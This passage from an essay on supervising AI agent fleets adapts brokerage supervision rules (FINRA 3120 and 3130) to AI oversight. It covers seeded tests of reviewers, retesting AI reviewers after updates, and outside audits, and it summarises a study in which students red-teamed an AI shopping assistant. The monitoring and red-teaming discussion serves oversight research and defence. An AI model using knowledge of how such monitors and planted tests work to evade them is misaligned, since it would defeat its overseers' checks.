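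Her right to refuse more work may matter most. If each agent produces five alerts a day and each alert takes three minutes to review, she can review 160 in eight hours, enough for 32 agents. The 300 agents would produce 1,500 a day, leaving 1,340 unread. The company might have started her with 30 agents and added a few each week, so that no single addition looked unreasonable. A workload cap would prevent this if no new agent could start until someone had the capacity to supervise it.

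Without that right, she should report the shortfall, and responsibility for it should move to the executive who sets the size of the fleet. That executive is in Kaminski's position and can hire reviewers or pause agents. Holding the overseer liable for the 1,340 unread alerts would punish someone who can't reduce them. It would still be fair to hold her responsible for the 160 she handles if she closes them without reading them.

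Dividing responsibility in this way could recreate the trouble at Salomon, with the overseer, the engineers and the executive each waiting for another to act. The SEC responded to that case by requiring that tasks be clearly assigned to specific people. If an agent sent a refund to the wrong account, the procedures might require the overseer to immediately suspend every agent with the same configuration, an engineer to find the cause, and the executive to decide when the agents restart. Mozer submitted two more unauthorised bids while Salomon's executives delayed for months, but a fleet of agents could repeat an error hundreds of times before the people responsible first met.

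### Evidence that would settle the argument

A company can't assign legal liability at random, but it can randomly vary internal accountability. It could tell half of its reviewers that a manager will examine each violation they miss and that the results will affect their appraisal, and judge the other half only as a team. Within each half, it could give some reviewers the power to suspend agents and to limit their own workload. It would then plant known violations in all four groups' work and count how many each group catches.

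If accountability raised detection only among reviewers who had that power, the company would have good reason not to hold reviewers accountable without it. If detection rose in both groups, the critics' worry about powerless overseers would be more about fairness than results. The company should also measure false alarms, needless escalations and the time reviewers spend on notes. If reviewers wrote longer notes but caught no more violations, that would suggest accountability mainly improves documentation.

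By a standard power calculation, the trial would need about 350 planted violations in each group to distinguish a 60% detection rate from a 70% one. It would need more in practice, because results from the same reviewer tend to be correlated. A poor appraisal is also a much milder threat than being barred from the industry, so the trial could understate both the benefit of liability and the fear it causes.

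It also could not show who avoids the job. To find out, researchers would have to follow firms over several years and record who applies for supervisory posts, who leaves them, and whether detection changes. FINRA could start by having its examiners record the size of review backlogs at randomly selected firms. After the next time it penalised an individual over a backlog, it could check whether backlogs fell faster at firms in the same line of business as that person's firm than at other firms, and whether the reviewers there were catching more violations or just closing alerts sooner.

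## Who checks the supervisory system itself?

Soon after Dennis Kaminski's firm stopped reading its Red Flag Blotter in 2004, NASD added a second layer of supervision that might have exposed the lapse. From December 2004, chief executives had to certify their firms' compliance processes (now FINRA Rule 3130), and from January 2005, firms had to test their own supervisory procedures (now FINRA Rule 3120).

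### What firms must test and report

Under FINRA's *3120. Supervisory Control System*, a firm names one or more principals to "test and verify" that its supervisory procedures are reasonably designed for its business. If the tests show a need, the principals amend the procedures or write new ones. At least once a year they send senior management a report that describes the controls, summarises the test results and significant exceptions, and lists the resulting changes.

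If a firm had gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous calendar year, its report must also, to the extent applicable to its business, tabulate the customer complaints and internal investigations it reported to FINRA and discuss that year's compliance work. The discussion must cover trading, investment banking, fraud prevention and sales practices, finance and operations, supervision, and anti-money laundering.

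Broker-dealers don't have to test every supervisory procedure every year. FINRA's *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lets them choose which to test based on risk, taking account of past deficiencies, complaints, new products, regulators' concerns and revenue. A firm can therefore review only some of its emails and, in a given year, not test how it chooses them. FINRA warns that a clean history doesn't justify leaving an area out. This is sensible, since an area may look clean only because nobody has tested it.

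A "test" may also involve no measurement. In 2005, NASD's *Guidance Regarding Rule 3012(a)(1) Requirement to Test and Verify* suggested that a firm list its businesses and the rules that apply to them, note what each rule requires and who supervises it, and compare the results with its written procedures. This would reveal that a firm had started selling options without a procedure for reviewing options trades, but not that a lexicon misses half the violations. The same limit applies to FINRA's own example of a control procedure, in which compliance staff read FINRA's weekly emails and update the firm's procedures when a rule changes.

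### What the chief executive certifies

FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain and review its compliance policies and supervisory procedures, modify them as the business and the law change, and periodically test their effectiveness. The chief executive must have met the chief compliance officer at least once in the preceding 12 months to discuss these processes, the firm's compliance efforts, any significant problems, and plans for new areas of business. A report describing the processes goes to the board and audit committee, if the firm has them, by their next meeting or within 45 days after the certification is signed, whichever is earlier.

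The chief executive certifies "only as to having processes in place". The certification does not cover whether staff followed the procedures, reviewers caught violations, or any violations occurred. The report behind it need not include any conclusions reached through those processes. A chief executive could therefore sign truthfully in a year when the firm's tests produced bad results, provided the firm had a process for running tests and changing its procedures. Those results would go to senior management in the Rule 3120 report, and the board might not see them unless the firm combined the two reports, as FINRA allows.

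Signing the certification does not by itself make the chief executive responsible for supervising a line of business. But a chief executive violates FINRA's rules by signing after the compliance officer has concluded that the certification lacks an adequate basis. This gives the compliance officer some influence, except at a firm where one person holds both jobs, which Rule 3130 permits.

### One test of an email system

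A more demanding test follows messages through every stage of review. In a hypothetical example, a tester at a brokerage firm takes one month of email and first compares the number of messages on the mail server, 220,000, with the number in the archive, 214,500. The archive is missing 5,500 messages, so nobody could have reviewed them. A count by branch shows that they all came from an office that had moved to a new server.

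Next the tester checks the lexicon, which flagged 6,400 of the archived messages. She sends 40 test messages that contain listed phrases, and the software flags 34. The six it misses all have the phrase in a scanned attachment. She also reads 600 randomly chosen unflagged messages and finds two violations. That suggests about 700 violations among the month's unflagged messages, although with only two found, the true number could be from under 100 to about 2,500.

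She then checks the reviewers. They closed 6,250 of the 6,400 alerts, and the other 150 are past the firm's five-day limit. A second principal reviews 200 of the closed alerts without seeing the original decisions and thinks nine needed follow-up. At that rate, reviewers wrongly closed about 280 alerts in the month.

The report to senior management lists the missing branch, the unread scans, the overdue alerts and the wrongly closed ones, along with the changes the firm made, such as a weekly count of messages by branch. A weaker test would check only whether the procedures name a reviewer and whether every alert is marked closed. It would find the 150 open alerts but miss the other problems.

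### Missing tests and false records

FINRA has penalised firms that did not test their supervisory controls at all. One firm with no relevant disciplinary history accepted a censure and a $5,000 fine for failing to test its controls and to document the results in its reports and certifications, according to Mondaq. Another fine, of $60,000, was partly for several years of missed tests, according to Quest CE, a compliance vendor.

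In a third case, from FINRA's December summary of disciplinary actions (FINRA, 2025), a firm had neither run the annual tests nor obtained the certifications. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Sanctions Firm for Supervisory Control and Inspection Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, puts the fine at $75,000. The firm had handed the review of trading to an affiliate, which looked only for insider trading. The firm had no procedures for supervising the affiliate's work, and a basic test would have included checking what the affiliate was looking for.

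In these cases, the firms did not run the tests. A firm that runs an uninformative test every year and files its report on time is less likely to be charged, even if its supervision is no better. When the penalty is $5,000, skipping the test may also cost less than doing it well.

Records of review can also be false. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024), a hearing panel suspended Centeno for 12 months and fined him $10,000 because he marked 383 reports of suspicious trading as reviewed without reviewing them. A tester who only counted review marks would have passed all 383. After FINRA fined Velocity Clearing $1 million over its trade surveillance, Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* warned firms against closing alerts without review.

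A second layer is useful because it can find a broken control, such as the faulty data feeds at Citigroup and JPMorgan, before anyone exploits it. But a firm that tests itself chooses what to test, how hard the test is and who grades it, and JPMorgan exempted its faulty feed from testing. FINRA accepts a self-assessment if it is adequate, and NASD thought that even a sole proprietor could review his own procedures. He might well notice a rule change he had overlooked, but he is unlikely to catch a kind of misconduct he doesn't recognise.

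### Seeded tests

The second principal in the email example might have been wrong about some of the nine alerts. In a seeded test, the tester knows the right answer because she planted the violation.

For an agent fleet, a tester from outside the review team should write the planted cases, keep the list secret and spread the cases over several weeks. A planted payment must look real to the reviewer without moving any money, and the tester must remove it from the accounts afterwards. The tester should also plant harmless items that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

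If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted violations, their estimated detection rate is 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 80% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way, the company would need to plant about 320 violations.

The company can use this rate to estimate how many real violations its reviewers missed. If the reviewers found 14 violations in the items they read that month, those items probably contained about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, so the reviewers missed about six. Based on the interval for the detection rate, the number missed is between about three and ten. Chance variation in the 14 adds more uncertainty.

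This estimate covers only items that reached a reviewer. In the earlier example, a lexicon flagged 12 of the 20 violations in a day's email. Reviewers who recognised 70% of those 12 would catch about eight, or roughly 42% of the total. The company can measure both stages together by planting cases before selection. With a random 2% sample, however, reviewers would see only about one of the 60 planted cases, so the company would have to put other cases directly into the review queue.

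An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness in catching one type of violation. The reviewers might have reached 42 by catching 19 of 20 oversized refunds, 16 of 20 payments to unverified accounts, and seven of 20 misleading messages to customers. The rate for misleading messages is then 35%, with an interval of 18% to 57%. If 80% of real violations were misleading messages and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the reviewers would catch about 46% of real violations, not 70%.

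The estimate depends most on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. Invented violations may be too obvious, so the tester should base many of them on past incidents and complaints. Planting cases also makes violations more common than usual, which may make reviewers more alert. Both problems would make the measured detection rate too high.

### Retesting after a change

Rule 3120 requires at least one report a year. NASD recognised that procedures can go out of date sooner, as a firm's products and practices change. An AI agent may change every week, so the company should retest its procedures after each change rather than wait for the annual report.

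| What changed | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | The agent makes new mistakes that the rules and reviewers miss | All stored failures, then a seeded test with new cases |
| Its instructions | An edit for one task affects others | Stored failures from every task, with extra cases for the edited one |
| Its tools | The log leaves out what the agent does with a new tool | A harmless action through each new tool, followed as far as the alert |
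| The AI reviewer | It stops recognising some violations | The same planted cases, before and after the change |

Human reviewers may remember planted cases, so they need new ones each time. A company can retest an AI reviewer on the same cases if it keeps them out of the reviewer's stored notes and training data. Suppose the reviewer caught 54 of 60 cases before an update and 48 afterwards, missing eight that it used to catch and catching two that it used to miss. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time. The company should therefore run each case several times and check what the eight newly missed cases have in common. If all eight are invoices in foreign currencies, the company has probably found a real fault.

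The company also needs to avoid changing the agent and its AI reviewer at the same time. Otherwise, a fall in reported violations could mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has got worse. Running the old reviewer on the new agent's log would help show which had happened. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) raises the same problem. It reports interviews with four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce, one of whom asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. To allow such a replay, a company has to keep the inputs, the context, the reason for the original verdict, and the versions of both the agent and the reviewer.

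### When AI helps with the checking

Park and colleagues also tested how AI help changes a human auditor's work. In February 2026, 71 students, most of them new to auditing, tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Each spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, which suggested attacks, flagged failures in the conversation, and drafted the report. About half worked alone first.

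With AI help, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without help. Individual students also tried a wider range of attacks, although the group as a whole had already covered every type without help.

The students relied heavily on the AI's assessments. The flagging agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same category of failure in 264 of those (96%). They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student felt more connected to the reports they wrote alone, and said that with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

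The AI may often have been right, so the students' agreement with it does not prove that they stopped thinking. However, they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, so they apparently kept the AI's failure category for many exchanges in which they did not believe the attack had worked. Some complained that the AI flagged harmless conversations.

The higher success rate is also uncertain. The students decided whether an attack had succeeded after seeing the AI's assessment, and no independent expert checked their judgements. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may partly reflect changed judgements rather than better attacks. The flagging agent and the shopping assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared blind spots. Students in a 12-minute exercise also had less at stake than a principal does, though professionals cut corners too, as Centeno's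 383 false marks show.

A company that gives its reviewers AI assessments should therefore test the person and the AI together. It could plant violations that the AI has wrongly passed as harmless and count how often the reviewers overrule it. If they overrule it in four cases out of 40, human review is correcting only 10% of those mistakes, even if every review is signed. The company could then have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for some decisions, and check whether they correct more of the mistakes.

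AI can also help write planted cases, and the wider range of attacks in the experiment suggests this would be useful. But one practitioner warned that generated prompts tend to "converge upon averages", so people should add unusual cases from real incidents.

### Self-testing and outside audit

Brokerage firms must have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested, but Rule 3120 does not require independent testing. According to the Federal Register (2006), the independent report alerts the firm to deficiencies and helps regulators confirm that the firm is correcting them. Firms can still fail to meet the requirement. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Sonenshine & Company LLC* describes a firm whose programme did not provide for independent testing each year from July 2017 to December 2023.

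A company can test its own agents every day and retest within hours of an update, using staff who know the logs. An outside auditor comes less often and needs time to understand the system. The auditor may also hesitate to be harsh with a paying client, but did not design the system and so is more likely to question an assumption such as JPMorgan's trust in exchange data. Outside checks matter more when agents deal with other companies' agents because, as Reid and colleagues point out, some of the resulting failures are outside any one organisation's control.

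The company and the auditor can check each other. The company could run the routine tests, while the auditor plants some test cases of its own and chooses which controls to examine without giving notice. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of the company's 60 cases (70%) but only 18 of the auditor's 40 (45%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The company's cases may be too easy, or its reviewers may have learned to recognise them. Either way, the company should not rely on the 70% figure.

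### Results that would show whether certification helps

FINRA intends Rule 3130 to bring business managers and compliance officers into closer contact. They could meet more often without the firm catching any more violations, so counting meetings or signatures would not show that supervision had improved.

Researchers can't easily use the rule's history to compare firms with and without the duty either, because it began for all firms on the same date. They could compare firms just above and just below $200 million in revenue, but that would test the effect of the extra content that larger firms must include in the Rule 3120 report, not the effect of the chief executive's signature.

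A trial would be more informative. FINRA could randomly assign volunteer firms to three groups, all of which would continue their annual tests. Chief executives in the first group would certify nothing, those in the second would sign the current certification, and those in the third would certify the measured results of a seeded test designed by outsiders. After two years, examiners would send harmless test records through every firm's surveillance and plant the same kinds of violation in its review queue.

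For each group, the published results should include the share of firms with a broken feed or rule, how long each fault had lasted, and the share of planted violations that reviewers caught. If 20% of firms had such a fault in one group and 10% in another, a trial with about 200 firms per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. FINRA has roughly 3,200 member firms, so the trial is feasible if enough of them volunteer.

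If the firms that signed the current certification did no better than those that signed nothing, FINRA would have little reason to keep it unchanged. If only the third group improved, the benefit would come from certifying results, and FINRA could rewrite the certification to require them. If fewer feeds broke but detection did not rise, executives would have repaired the software without making reviewers better at recognising violations.
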